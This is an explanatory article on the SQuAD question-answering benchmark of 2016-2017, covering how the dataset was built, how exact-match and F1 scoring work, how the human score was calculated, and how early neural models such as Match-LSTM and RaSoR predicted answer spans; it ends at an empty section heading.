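# Neural reading comprehension on SQuAD in 2016 and 2017: how fast models approached the human score

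## What was SQuAD, and how were answers scored?

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) is a benchmark for machine reading that Stanford University released in June 2016. Its creators expected it to stay difficult for some time, but neural networks closed most of the gap between machine and human scores in about 18 months.

On Stanford's public SQuAD leaderboard, which scores entries from 0 to 100, the best entry in August 2016 was about 20 points below the human score. By the end of December 2017, the gap was about 3 points. How much these gaps matter depends on what the questions asked and on the scoring rule, which is fairly blunt.

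### The task

A computer receives a paragraph from Wikipedia and a question about it. It has to return the answer as a span, meaning an unbroken stretch of words copied from the paragraph.

*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a paragraph on the weather. The paragraph describes precipitation as condensed water vapor that "falls under gravity", so the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity". It lists the main forms of precipitation as drizzle, rain, sleet, snow, graupel and hail, and a question that names the other five and asks for another main form has the answer "graupel". It also explains that droplets grow by colliding with other drops or with ice crystals "within a cloud", which is the answer to a question about where droplets collide with ice crystals.

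A reader can answer the graupel question by elimination, without knowing what graupel is. The gravity question is slightly harder because the sentence with the answer does not contain the word "causes". The reader has to find the part about falling and then work out that "under" introduces a cause here, not a location.

The computer must pick the answer from all the spans in the paragraph, without a list of options. A paragraph of 100 words contains 5,050 different spans (100 × 101 / 2), and many differ by only a word or two, such as "gravity", "under gravity" and "falls under gravity". Rajpurkar and colleagues sorted the answers in the development set by type and found that about 20% were dates or other numbers, 33% were names of people, places and other entities, and 32% were ordinary noun phrases such as "property damage". The remaining 16% or so were mostly verb phrases, adjective phrases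 and whole clauses.

The span format excludes yes/no questions, counting questions and any "why" question whose answer the text only implies, as Manning noted in the Stanford lecture *(Textual) Question Answering*. However, it allows a short program to mark the answers, which is much harder when a computer can phrase its answer freely.

### Why the field wanted a new dataset

By 2016 most researchers treated reading comprehension as something a program could learn, given many examples of a passage, a question and its answer. MCTest, a 2013 collection of short fictional stories with multiple-choice questions, had 2,640 questions, only 1,480 of them for training. *Neural Reading Comprehension and Beyond* (Chen, 2018) compares that with the 39,832 examples that researchers had for training programs on grammar alone, a narrower task.

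The large datasets of the time had a different problem. In 2015 researchers at DeepMind took CNN and *Daily Mail* articles that came with bullet-point summaries, blanked out one name in a bullet point, and had programs fill it in from the article. They also replaced every name with a code such as "@entity6" so that programs could not rely on general knowledge. This produced around a million questions at almost no cost, but nobody had written them as questions, and every answer was a single name. Chen, who had studied the data closely with colleagues, judged it noisy, partly because the software that tracked names through each article made mistakes. Rajpurkar and colleagues called such data "semi-synthetic" and set out to collect enough questions from people to train a neural network.

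### How Stanford built the dataset

SQuAD's paragraphs come from 536 articles drawn at random from the 10,000 English Wikipedia articles that ranked highest on PageRank, a measure of importance based on links. Discarding every paragraph shorter than 500 characters left 23,215 paragraphs. Whole articles were then assigned at random to a training set (80%), a development set (10%) and a test set (10%), so that no program would be tested on an article it had trained on. The subjects range widely. The 48 development articles listed in Stanford's *Explore SQuAD* include *Super Bowl 50*, *Black Death*, *Prime number*, *Doctor Who* and *European Union law*.

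Crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk wrote the questions. Stanford recruited people in the United States or Canada with a long record of accepted work on the site, paid them $9 an hour, and suggested spending four minutes on each paragraph. Each worker wrote up to five questions on a paragraph and highlighted the shortest piece of text that answered each one. The instructions encouraged hard questions in the worker's own words, with a reminder above every paragraph, and the interface blocked copying and pasting from the text. This mattered because if a question repeats a sentence almost word for word, a program can find the answer by matching strings.

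These precautions only partly worked. The workers could see the paragraph as they wrote their questions, and many of the questions paraphrase sentences in the text. Wang and Jiang (2016) observed this in *Machine Comprehension Using Match-LSTM and Answer Pointer* and designed their model around it.

SQuAD contained 107,785 questions with answers. For each development and test question, Stanford asked other workers for at least two more answers, bringing the total to three or more. These workers saw the paragraph and the questions but not the original answers. They were asked to select the shortest span that answered each question, at a suggested pace of five questions in two minutes. The extra answers made the scoring more forgiving, and Stanford also used them to calculate the human score.

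Two versions of this dataset appear in the early papers. Rajpurkar and colleagues tested their own programs on version 1.0, while the leaderboard of 2016 to 2018 used version 1.1. By the count that Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, gave, version 1.1 has 87,599 training questions, 10,570 development questions and 9,533 test questions, which makes 107,702, or 83 fewer than the 2016 total. The more important point is that early comparisons mix the two. Wang and Jiang, for instance, ran their models on version 1.1 and printed the results beside Stanford's scores from version 1.0, so small differences between the two sets of numbers mean little. (Version 2.0, from 2018, added more than 50,000 questions that the paragraph does not answer. In version 1.1 every question has an answer.)

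Stanford published the training and development sets and kept the test set secret. To get an official score, a team uploaded its program to CodaLab, an online platform for running experiments, and got it working on the public development questions. Stanford then ran the program on the hidden test questions. Rajpurkar, Koo and Liang (2017) wrote in *CS224n Competition on The Stanford Question Answering Dataset with CodaLab* that the main reason was to protect the integrity of the results, since nobody could train a model on the test answers, deliberately or by accident. Because Stanford had the programs, it could also rerun them later on new questions or combine several into one. By April 2017, more than 17 teams from companies and universities had submitted programs.

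Teams could still adapt to the test by submitting a model, looking at its score, changing something and submitting again, and the leaderboard shows successive entries from the same groups. Even so, a score on hidden questions is far better evidence than a score that a team computes itself.

### Exact match and F1

Stanford's scoring script for version 1.1, *evaluate11.py*, first converts the model's answer and the reference answers to lowercase and removes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". It then computes two scores.

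Under exact match (EM), an answer earns 1 if it is identical to any of the reference answers after cleaning, and 0 otherwise. A program's EM score is the percentage of questions on which it earns 1.

F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision is the fraction of words in the computer's answer that also occur in the reference. Recall is the fraction of words in the reference that also occur in the computer's answer. F1 combines them:

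F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Rajpurkar and colleagues mention a pair of answers that shows how EM and F1 differ. Suppose the computer answers "monsoon trough" and the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough". They are not identical, so EM is 0. For F1, the script drops "the" from the reference, which leaves four words. Both words of the computer's answer are among those four, so precision is 2/2 = 1 and recall is 2/4 = 0.5. F1 is then 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.67.

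If another worker had highlighted just "monsoon trough", the same answer would have earned full marks on both measures, because the script compares the answer with each reference and keeps the best score. It then averages these scores over all questions and multiplies by 100.

Counting words is a crude way to compare meanings. One development question asks what largely funds private schools, if not taxation, and the reference answers are "tuition", "charging their students tuition" and "tuition" again. A model that returned "charging their students" would leave out the key word, "tuition", but still earn an F1 of 0.86 because all three of its words occur in the longer reference. A sensible answer can also score zero on EM if no worker highlighted it.

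An exact match always earns an F1 of 1, so a program's F1 can never be lower than its EM. In practice F1 is a good deal higher, for people as well as programs. The published human scores on version 1.1 are 82.3 EM and 91.2 F1. Manning treats F1 as the primary and more reliable measure, because EM depends heavily on whether a system picks exactly the same boundaries as a worker, and something as trivial as a line break can affect the worker's choice.

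### The scores to beat

Rajpurkar and colleagues also supplied the first computer scores for later teams to compare with. In all of their programs, a parser (software that breaks a sentence into its grammatical parts) first produced a list of phrases from the paragraph, and the program then chose one.

Considering only phrases that the parser had marked as units cut thousands of possible spans to a manageable number, but it also excluded many correct answers. Only 77.3% of the correct answers in the development set were such phrases, so the second stage could not get much beyond 77 EM, however well it chose. F1 could go higher, since a neighboring phrase might share words with the right answer. *End-to-End Answer Chunk Extraction and Ranking for Reading Comprehension* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues at IBM, 2017) put the coverage lower, at around 70%. The IBM team stressed that training could not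 improve it. They instead collected the part-of-speech patterns of answers in the training set, and a list of candidates built from those patterns contained the right answer for more than 90% of development questions.

| Program (version 1.0 test set) | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 1.3 | 4.3 |
| Sliding window | 12.5 | 19.7 |
| Sliding window with word distances | 13.0 | 20.0 |
| Logistic regression | 40.4 | 51.0 |

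The sliding window method, which the MCTest researchers had devised, involves no learning. The Stanford version first found the sentences that shared the most words and word pairs with the question. It then chose among the phrases in those sentences by counting word overlap inside a window of text that it moved along the passage.

Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, does learn. It describes each candidate phrase with a set of features, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and picks the phrase with the highest total. Training finds the weights that make the right phrases score highest. Some features were simple, such as the phrase's length or the number of question words to its left. Most paired specific words or grammatical links. For the precipitation question, one feature recorded that "cause" was in the question and "under" was next to the candidate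 phrase.

The model had 180 million features, roughly 2,000 for every training question, and it partly memorized its training data. It scored 91.7 F1 on the training questions and 51.0 on the development questions. The word-pair features caused much of the memorizing, but they were also the most useful group, and without them the development score fell to 45.4. The model picked the correct sentence 79.3% of the time, and most of its errors came from choosing the wrong words within that sentence.

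### What neural networks brought

Chen gives an example of why this approach had trouble going further. A paragraph describes Harvard's library system as "comprising 79 individual libraries", and the question asks how many libraries "make up" the main library. To connect the two, a logistic regression needs a feature for "comprising" in the text together with "make up" in the question. Most such pairs, including this one, are too rare in the training data for the model to learn a reliable weight.

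A neural network uses no hand-written features. It passes the text through layers of arithmetic that contain many numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts these little by little to reduce the errors on the training questions. The networks that Wang and Jiang trained on SQuAD had between 882,000 and 3.2 million parameters, far fewer than the number of features in the logistic regression.

Such a network needs words as numbers. A word embedding is a list of numbers, typically 300, that stands for one word. Researchers compute embeddings from very large collections of ordinary text. Because words that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings, "car" and "vehicle" end up with similar lists. What a network learns about one word then carries over to the other, even if the other never appeared in training. Wang and Jiang used a ready-made set of embeddings called GloVe and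 left it unchanged. In a set like this, a word has the same embedding in every sentence.

Most of the 2016 and 2017 models got the context from an LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that processes a text one word at a time and keeps a running memory, stored as a list of numbers, of what came before. At each word it computes how much of the old memory to keep and how much of the new word to add. Many models run one LSTM forward through the paragraph and another backward, then join the results, so that the numbers for each word reflect the text on both sides of it.

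An LSTM alone has to squeeze everything it has processed into one memory of fixed size. Attention gets around this by going back to the individual words. The network computes a score *s* for each word, which measures how relevant that word is to whatever the network is processing at the moment, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of word *i* = exp(*s*ᵢ) / (exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + … + exp(*s*ₙ))

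The network then averages all the words' lists of numbers using these weights, so words with high scores contribute the most and irrelevant words contribute almost nothing. In a SQuAD model, attention typically links the paragraph to the question. For example, when a well-trained model processes "falls" in the precipitation paragraph, it would put a high weight on "fall" in the question.

An ensemble combines the predictions of several trained networks, so that the others may correct one network's mistakes. On the development set, Wang and Jiang's ensemble reached 76.8 F1, against 72.7 for a single model of the same design. The leaderboard marks most entries as ensembles or single models, and comparing one team's ensemble with another team's single model can make a new design look several points better or worse than it is.

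## What did the human score measure?

The human score on the SQuAD 1.1 leaderboard measures how closely the words one crowdworker highlighted matched the words other crowdworkers highlighted for the same question.

### How Stanford calculated it

Workers had given three or more answers to each development and test question. Rajpurkar and colleagues treated the second answer as a prediction and scored it against the others with the usual EM and F1 rules. They describe the resulting figure as "based on interannotator agreement", but the leaderboard lists it only as "Human Performance".

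Stanford suggested a pace that gave the workers only 24 seconds per question, including the time to read the paragraph. It paid them $9 an hour, the same as the question writers. Workers could submit a question blank if they found no answer in the paragraph, and at least one worker did so for 2.6% of the questions.

The human result for a single question can depend on whose answer is listed second. Suppose three workers understand a paragraph equally well, but two highlight "movement of the monsoon trough" and the third highlights "monsoon trough". If the third worker's answer is listed second, the human result for that question is 0 on EM and 0.67 on F1. If either of the others is second, it is 1 on both.

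Rajpurkar and colleagues found that most mismatches came from one worker including a phrase that another left out, and few reflected real disagreement about the answer. Their breakdown of the development set by answer type fits this. Workers scored 95.4 F1 on names of people and 93.9 on dates, but 84.5 on clauses and 82.4 on verb phrases, where it is often less obvious where the answer starts and stops. Their scores also stayed about level however much the grammar of the question differed from that of the sentence containing the answer, while the logistic regression did worse as the difference grew. If workers had often misread the text, their scores should have fallen too.

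The 2021 edition of the AI Index, Stanford's annual survey of the field, wrongly says that people answered multiple-choice questions after reading Wikipedia articles. The error matters because two people can both answer a SQuAD question correctly but highlight different words, whereas on a multiple-choice test they would choose the same option.

### Why are there several human scores?

Stanford has published three pairs of scores from this procedure. On version 1.0, workers scored 80.3 EM and 90.5 F1 on the development set, but 77.0 and 86.8 on the test set. On the version 1.1 test set, the scores are 82.304 EM and 91.221 F1.

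Rajpurkar and colleagues put the lowest F1 figure, 86.8, in their abstract. Stanford's leaderboard uses the highest, 91.2, and credits it to the same 2016 paper, although the figure does not appear there. A model with 87 F1 would have beaten the human score in the paper's abstract but trailed the one on the leaderboard by about four points. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) describes 91.2 as the score on the development set, but the leaderboard gives it for the test set.

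Stanford does not seem to have published a reason for the rise. The best clue is in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020), by Miller, Krauth and colleagues, who rebuilt the dataset's production process with the original code. The cleaning steps they list for version 1.1 are tidying the spaces in answers, filtering out malformed answers, and removing articles left with fewer than two questions per paragraph on average.

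Removing questions would explain less than one point of the rise in the human score, even if all 83 questions missing from version 1.1 came from the test set and workers had scored zero on every one. The score rose by 5.3 points on EM and 4.4 on F1, so Stanford must also have changed the answers or the way it scored them.

EM and F1 also rose by similar amounts. Correcting the boundaries of nearly right answers would have raised EM much more than F1, because those answers already had most of the F1 credit. So many of the affected answers had probably scored zero before, as a blank or garbled answer would. This is only a guess from the numbers, but it suggests that the version 1.0 test figure was partly an artifact of bad data and that 91.2 is the better of the two.

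### One reference fewer

Even the corrected figure does not compare people and models equally. When a question has three answers, Stanford scores the worker against only two of them, because the third is the worker's own, but scores a model against all three. The script keeps the best match, so an extra reference can raise a score but never lower it.

Suppose a question has two equally sensible answers, a short phrase and a longer one, and 80% of workers highlight the short one.

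- **A worker scored against two others** fails on EM in two situations. Either the worker picks the short phrase and both others pick the long one (0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 3.2%), or the reverse happens (0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 12.8%). That leaves an average EM of 84.
- **A model that behaves exactly like a fourth worker** has three references to match. By the same calculation its average EM is about 89.
- **A model that always gives the short phrase** fails only if all three workers chose the long one (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%). Its average EM is just over 99.

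None of the three reads better than the others. The five-point gap between the worker and the imitation worker comes entirely from the number of references. The further ten points come from consistency, since a model that has learned the most common way to choose where an answer starts and ends will score higher than the people it learned from. The differences disappear on questions with only one sensible answer, so the effect on the whole test set is smaller than in this example, but it always favors the model.

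The model also has far more chance to learn what workers tend to highlight, because it trains on tens of thousands of their answers. Miller and colleagues point out that the crowdworkers did not know the usual style of SQuAD answers, such as how much detail to include, and got no feedback on how they were doing.

### Later estimates

In their 2018 paper on version 2.0, Rajpurkar and colleagues at Stanford wrote that their earlier test probably underestimated human accuracy because it evaluated a single person per question. For version 2.0 they hired new workers, suggested one minute per question, raised the pay to $10.50 an hour and collected an average of 4.8 answers per question. They took the most common answer as the human prediction, choosing the shorter one in a tie. People scored 86.8 EM and 89.5 F1 this way. This F1 is lower than the earlier 91.2 despite the better method, but the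 two are not comparable, because about half of the version 2.0 test questions have no answer and workers had to notice that.

Two other groups ran new human tests on version 1.1 questions. Jia and Liang needed a human baseline for an experiment in which they added misleading sentences to paragraphs. They showed each of 1,000 unaltered development questions to three crowdworkers and took the majority answer, or a random one if all three differed. These answers scored 92.6 F1.

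That score is only 1.4 points above the leaderboard figure, and the difference may be mostly noise. Miller and colleagues calculated a margin of error of about one point in either direction for a test of about 1,000 questions. These workers' answers were also compared with the full set of references, because none of the references was their own. Voting may have helped less than expected, since it can only correct a worker when the other two agree.

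Three members of Miller's team, graduate students and postdocs, took the test themselves. Each first answered 500 practice questions from the training set and compared their answers with the reference answers, then answered about 1,000 development questions in the interface the crowdworkers had used. Their F1 scores were 94.9, 94.9 and 95.6, averaging 95.1, and their EM scores were 89.1, 88.7 and 90.5.

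| Source | Questions | Human answer | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajpurkar and colleagues | Version 1.0 development set | One crowdworker | 80.3 | 90.5 |
| Rajpurkar and colleagues | Version 1.0 test set | One crowdworker | 77.0 | 86.8 |
| Stanford leaderboard | Version 1.1 test set | One crowdworker | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| Jia and Liang | 1,000 development questions | Majority of three crowdworkers | – | 92.6 |
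| Miller and colleagues | About 1,000 development questions | One trained researcher (average of three) | 89.4 | 95.1 |

The researchers beat the leaderboard's human score by about 4 points on F1 and 7 on EM. The F1 margin is well outside sampling error. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from practice, because the researchers were also more educated than a typical crowdworker, had a stake in the result, and had the extra reference. But EM rose more than F1, as one would expect if practice mainly taught them where SQuAD answers usually start and stop.

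The appropriate human score depends on the claim being tested. A score of 91.2 is a reasonable standard for the claim that a model reads better than a hurried crowdworker. If the claim is that it reads better than people can, 95.1 is a much better standard, although it comes from a small sample of three researchers.

Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, make a similar complaint about benchmarks for natural language understanding (NLU). In chess, IBM's Deep Blue had to play Garry Kasparov, but language researchers often estimate the human level loosely and treat it as a fixed threshold. On SQuAD 1.1, they argue, scoring an arbitrary worker against two others probably makes people look worse than they are. They also suspect that low pay hurt the results. For most tasks in SuperGLUE, another language benchmark, the organizers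 paid $23.75 an hour and only kept workers who did at least as well as the median in a practice round. The point about pay is plausible, but they did not test it or separate the effect of pay from those of time pressure and practice.

### Why EM stays below 100

Better people and better conditions would still not produce a score of 100, because the references list only some of the good answers.

In *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (2022), Bulian, Buck and colleagues collected model answers on SQuAD that matched none of the references, and asked people to compare each one with a reference. An answer passed if it gave at least the same relevant information and added nothing misleading or superfluous. The raters accepted 55% of the pairs. When several people rated the same pair, they all agreed more than 88% of the time.

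Their examples show that word overlap can fail in both directions:

| Question (shortened) | Reference | Model's answer | F1 | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose army liberated Warsaw in 1806? | Napoleon's | Napoleon | 0 | Yes |
| How much will sea levels rise by 2100? | 50–140 cm | 0.5–1.4 m | 0 | Yes |
| What types of teachers are retiring the most? | secondary school teachers | secondary school | 0.8 | Yes |
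| What is typical of Southern California's weather, besides sunny days? | infrequent rain | rain | 0.67 | No |
| What do people believe about NP and co-NP? | NP is not equal to co-NP | P is not equal to NP | 0.84 | No |

"Rain" leaves out the whole point of the answer, yet it gets the same 0.67 as the earlier answer "monsoon trough", which left out nothing important. A script that counts words can't separate these cases, because deciding which words matter requires the question and occasionally the paragraph.

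Bulian and colleagues found that F1 tracked human judgment better as the number of reference answers grew. But collecting them costs money, and each new one is less likely to differ from those already collected.

The 55% figure is for models' answers, so it does not apply directly to the human score, but most of the workers' misses were also differences in wording. If only half of those misses were acceptable answers, human accuracy would be about 91% rather than 82%.

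Some questions are also flawed. Rajpurkar and colleagues checked 192 development questions by hand and labeled 6.1% as ambiguous, meaning they disagreed with the worker's answer or the question had no unique answer. One asks for "the main goal" of criminal punishment when the text only mentions "a major goal". Miller and colleagues did the same for 192 questions from version 1.1 and found 1.6%, so the share of ambiguous questions depends partly on who is judging.

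The practical limit on EM seems to be around 90. The trained researchers averaged 89.4 EM and 95.1 F1, strikingly close to the 90.6 and 95.7 of the best model on the leaderboard, from 2021. These results don't prove that higher scores are impossible. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) argues more generally that most such datasets are crowdsourced with limited quality control, so there is no reason to expect that a perfect score is achievable.

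### Replacing the script with a language model

Researchers now often ask a large language model to judge whether an answer is right. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this on four other reading datasets that, like SQuAD, use EM and F1. Eight language models answered the questions, and two of the researchers marked 1,288 of the answers as correct or incorrect. The team then compared these marks with those from the scoring script and three other language models.

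The correlation with human judgment was 0.22 for EM, 0.40 for F1 and 0.85 for the best language model judge, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That judge was weakest on questions about people's jobs, where the correlation fell to 0.35, partly because it was unclear how many of a person's jobs an answer needed to include. The researchers also found very little sign that models favored their own answers.

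These numbers make EM look worse than it was for the SQuAD models of 2016 and 2017. Ho and colleagues tested chat models, which write answers in their own words. A chat model scores zero on EM if it writes "93.5%" where the reference has "93.5", or if it replies in a full sentence. The early SQuAD models could only copy spans from the paragraph, so their answers looked much more like the references. The study is also small, with one person marking each answer.

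Ho and colleagues started with 200 questions and discarded 39 because the reference answer was wrong. This problem is relevant to any dataset of this type, and a better judge doesn't solve it, because it would still compare the model's answer with a mistake.

### What researchers now ask of a human baseline

Recent guidance on human baselines covers most of the weak points in the SQuAD human score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and how long they had. It also asks for any important differences between the human and AI tests. In 2016, Rajpurkar and colleagues gave the recruitment criteria, the pay and the suggested pace. They did not say how many workers supplied the answers, or point out that models would be scored against an extra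 reference answer.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools as the AI system, and recruiting a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. SQuAD partly met these recommendations because people and models both had to answer with a span. It fell well short on examples, and the practice round that Miller and colleagues added is an easy way to narrow that difference.

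Equal conditions matter because a score reflects the test setup as well as the test taker's ability. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) draws on a distinction from psychology between performance, what someone does on a particular test, and competence, what they are able to do. The SQuAD workers' 24-second pace and lack of practice both suggest that their performance understated their competence.

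Few benchmarks meet these standards even now. *HumanVQA* (2026), a study of human baselines for questions about images, audited 101 benchmark reports. Only 49 had a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for the people who took the test.

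## How did the first neural models find answers?

The neural models built for SQuAD between August and December 2016 share a basic plan. The network first encodes the paragraph and the question, giving each word a list of numbers that reflects the words around it. It then uses attention to match the paragraph against the question, which adds information about the question to each paragraph word's list. From these updated lists, it predicts where the answer starts and ends. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Machine Reading Comprehension*, found much the same plan across the reading models they surveyed, and counted the input word embeddings as a separate stage.

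The models differ in how they match the question with the passage and in what they predict. Nearly every step uses softmax, the formula that turns attention scores into weights.

### Matching the paragraph word by word

The earliest of these models, from August 2016, is Match-LSTM with Answer Pointer. Wang and Jiang, at Singapore Management University, had originally designed its central part to decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first. That network read the second sentence one word at a time and compared each word with the first sentence. For SQuAD, they replaced the first sentence with the question and the second with the paragraph.

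An ordinary LSTM first runs through the paragraph and the question separately and produces a list of 150 numbers for each word. Call these lists *p*ᵢ for paragraph word *i* and *q*ⱼ for question word *j*. The match-LSTM then goes through the paragraph again, and at each paragraph word it scores every question word:

*s*ᵢⱼ = *w* · tanh(*A* *q*ⱼ + *B* *p*ᵢ + *C* *r*ᵢ₋₁ + *b*)

*A*, *B*, *C*, *b* and *w* are parameters that training adjusts, and tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. The term *r*ᵢ₋₁ is the match-LSTM's memory after the previous paragraph word, so the score for a pair of words also depends on what came earlier in the paragraph. Softmax over the *n* question words turns these scores into attention weights *α*ᵢⱼ, which measure how well paragraph word *i* matches question word *j*. The network uses these weights to average the question words, and puts the result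 end to end with the paragraph word's own list. This combined vector has 300 numbers and is the input to the match-LSTM:

*z*ᵢ = [*p*ᵢ ; *α*ᵢ₁*q*₁ + … + *α*ᵢₙ*q*ₙ]

*r*ᵢ = LSTM(*z*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ₋₁)

In the precipitation paragraph, "gravity" does not resemble anything in the question. But when the match-LSTM reaches it, the memory can already reflect that "falls", two words earlier, matched "fall" in the question. A second match-LSTM runs through the paragraph backward, and the network joins the two results for each word.

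Many paragraph words match nothing in the question, but softmax always assigns the question words weights that add up to 1. The August version therefore added an empty word to the end of the question so that it could receive the weight when no real word matched.

Wang and Jiang plotted the weights for a paragraph about Nikola Tesla's schooling. For the question about the language of his classes, "German" in the paragraph had a high weight on "language" in the question, and the model answered correctly. For the question about who influenced him, "who" lined up with "teacher", the word just before the correct name. For "Why did Tesla go to Karlovac?" the weights were spread out, and no word clearly lined up with "why". The model still found the right phrase, but it returned "to attend school at the Higher Real Gymnasium", while the listed answer starts at "attend". Because of the extra word,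 the answer is not an exact match and its F1 is 0.92.

### Two positions instead of a string of words

The answer pointer on top of the match-LSTM is based on Pointer Networks, a 2015 design whose outputs can only be items from its input. The answer pointer computes attention weights over the positions in the paragraph and uses them as probabilities. Wang and Jiang tried two ways of using it.

Their sequence model picks the answer one word at a time. After each pick it chooses again among all the paragraph's positions, plus a special position that means "stop":

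p(answer) = p(first word) × p(second word | first word) × … × p(stop | all the words so far)

Nothing forces the words it picks to stand next to each other in the paragraph. The boundary model picks only two positions, and the answer is everything between them:

p(answer) = p(start) × p(end | start)

On the development set, the sequence model scored 68.2 F1 and the boundary model 71.2. In the August versions, the boundary model's lead was larger on exact match (59.1 to 54.4) than on F1 (70.0 to 68.1).

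The sequence model tended to stop too early. Wang and Jiang found that its answers averaged 2.4 words, compared with 3.0 for the boundary model and 3.1 for the crowdworkers. The gap was much wider on MS MARCO, a Microsoft dataset of search queries with longer answers, where the reference answers averaged 16.3 words, the boundary model's 15.7 and the sequence model's 6.7. An answer that ends too early can still get partial credit on F1 but gets none on EM, which fits the larger EM gain.

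Longer answers hurt the sequence model because it has to make more correct picks. Roughly, if each pick were independent and right 90% of the time, the boundary model, which always makes two picks, would succeed 81% of the time. The sequence model picks every word and then a stop, so it would succeed 66% of the time on a three-word answer, which takes four picks, and 31% of the time on a ten-word answer, which takes eleven. Real picks are not independent, and choosing the next word is easy once an answer has begun, but the model must still decide whether to stop after every word.

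A cleaner test came in November from Lee, Salant and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Recurrent Span Representations for Extractive Question Answering*. They kept the encoder fixed and changed only what the network learned to predict:

| What the network predicts | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| For each word, whether it is in the answer | 57.9 | 69.7 |
| For each word, whether it begins the answer, continues it or lies outside | 63.9 | 73.0 |
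| The first and last words, separately | 65.3 | 75.1 |
| One choice among all spans | 66.4 | 74.9 |

Labeling each word separately makes the task hardest to learn because the network has to consider every possible set of words. A 100-word paragraph has 5,050 spans but 2¹⁰⁰ sets of words, nearly all of them useless as answers. Predicting an answer's two endpoints rules out most of these sets and raises F1 by more than 5 points. Scoring whole spans adds another 1.1 points of EM but doesn't improve F1. Lee and colleagues say this is because scoring whole spans helps the network place clean boundaries but not find the right region of the text.

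### Searching for the best span

A network that produces start and end probabilities has not yet chosen an answer. The simplest way to choose is to take the most likely start and the most likely end, but these may not fit together. Here is a small example with a paragraph of three words:

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the answer starts here | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
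| Probability that the answer ends here | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The best start is word 3 and the best end is word 1, so the answer would end before it begins. Span search multiplies the two probabilities for every span in which the end does not come before the start, and keeps the highest product:

| Span | Product |
|---|---|
| Word 1 | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 |
| Words 1–2 | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 |
| Words 1–3 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |
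| Word 2 | 0.3 × 0.4 = **0.12** |
| Words 2–3 | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 |
| Word 3 | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 |

The answer is word 2 alone, although word 2 is neither the most likely start nor the most likely end. A greedy method, which picks the most likely start first and then looks for an end, would start at word 3 and choose a span half as likely. Lee and colleagues criticized Match-LSTM for this kind of greedy decoding.

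A program can find the best pair of start and end words in one pass through the paragraph. It remembers the highest start probability so far and multiplies it by the end probability of each word it reaches. In the example, it would compute 0.1 × 0.5, 0.3 × 0.4 and 0.6 × 0.1, and keep the largest product. The work grows in proportion to the length of the paragraph, while the work of trying every pair grows with the square of the length.

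Valid spans can still be far too long. Suppose a paragraph contains two plausible answers, one at words 10–11 and another at words 80–81. The network gives words 10 and 80 start probabilities of 0.5 and 0.45, and words 11 and 81 end probabilities of 0.4 and 0.55. Multiplying the start and end probabilities gives the two plausible answers scores of 0.20 and about 0.25, but the 72-word span from word 10 to word 81 scores highest, at 0.275.

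Wang and Jiang avoided this by considering only spans of up to 15 words. The limit excludes the few longer answers, but it raised the boundary model's F1 score from 71.2 to 72.7 without any change to the network.

The deeper problem in that example is that the end probabilities are the same whichever start the program picks. Match-LSTM's formula makes the end depend on the start, but the network only feeds forward an average of the paragraph words, weighted by their start probabilities. Most later systems dropped even this weak link and predicted the two positions independently, as *Rethinking the Objectives of Extractive Question Answering* (2020) describes. *Penalizing Confident Predictions on Largely Perturbed Inputs Does Not Improve Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) did the same to save computation, and found that it did not lower accuracy on questions like those in training.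 Lee and colleagues' comparison also suggests that the loss is small.

### Scoring whole spans

Two of the 2016 models avoided the problem by giving each candidate span its own score. In IBM's Dynamic Chunk Reader, Yu and colleagues ran one recurrent network forward through the paragraph and another backward. They represented each candidate by joining the forward network's output at its first word with the backward network's output at its last word. These outputs mostly reflect the text on either side of the candidate, and they worked better than an average over the words inside it. The model then compared each candidate with the question and applied softmax across all the candidates.

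The model by Yu and colleagues scored 62.5 EM and 71.0 F1 on the test set. Restricting its candidates to the part-of-speech patterns of known answers slightly lowered F1 on the development set, from 71.2 to 70.8, so the network did not need this grammatical filter. Marking paragraph words that also occur in the question added 2.2 points, and FastQA, a deliberately simple model from 2017, relied heavily on the same signal.

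Lee and colleagues' model, RaSoR, similarly describes a span by the outputs of a two-way LSTM at its first and last words. The LSTM runs over the paragraph only once and all the spans share the result, so it is practical to score every span. An average development paragraph has 141 words and therefore 10,011 spans. RaSoR considers only spans of up to 30 words, which leaves 3,795. It reached 75.5 F1 on the test set.

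A good span score can hide some of the model's errors. For one question, the answer was "Egyptians", from the phrase "Egyptians against the British", but the model gave "British" almost the same probability. Both words name groups of people and appear close to words from the question, and the model had trouble telling which group the question was about.

### Attention in both directions

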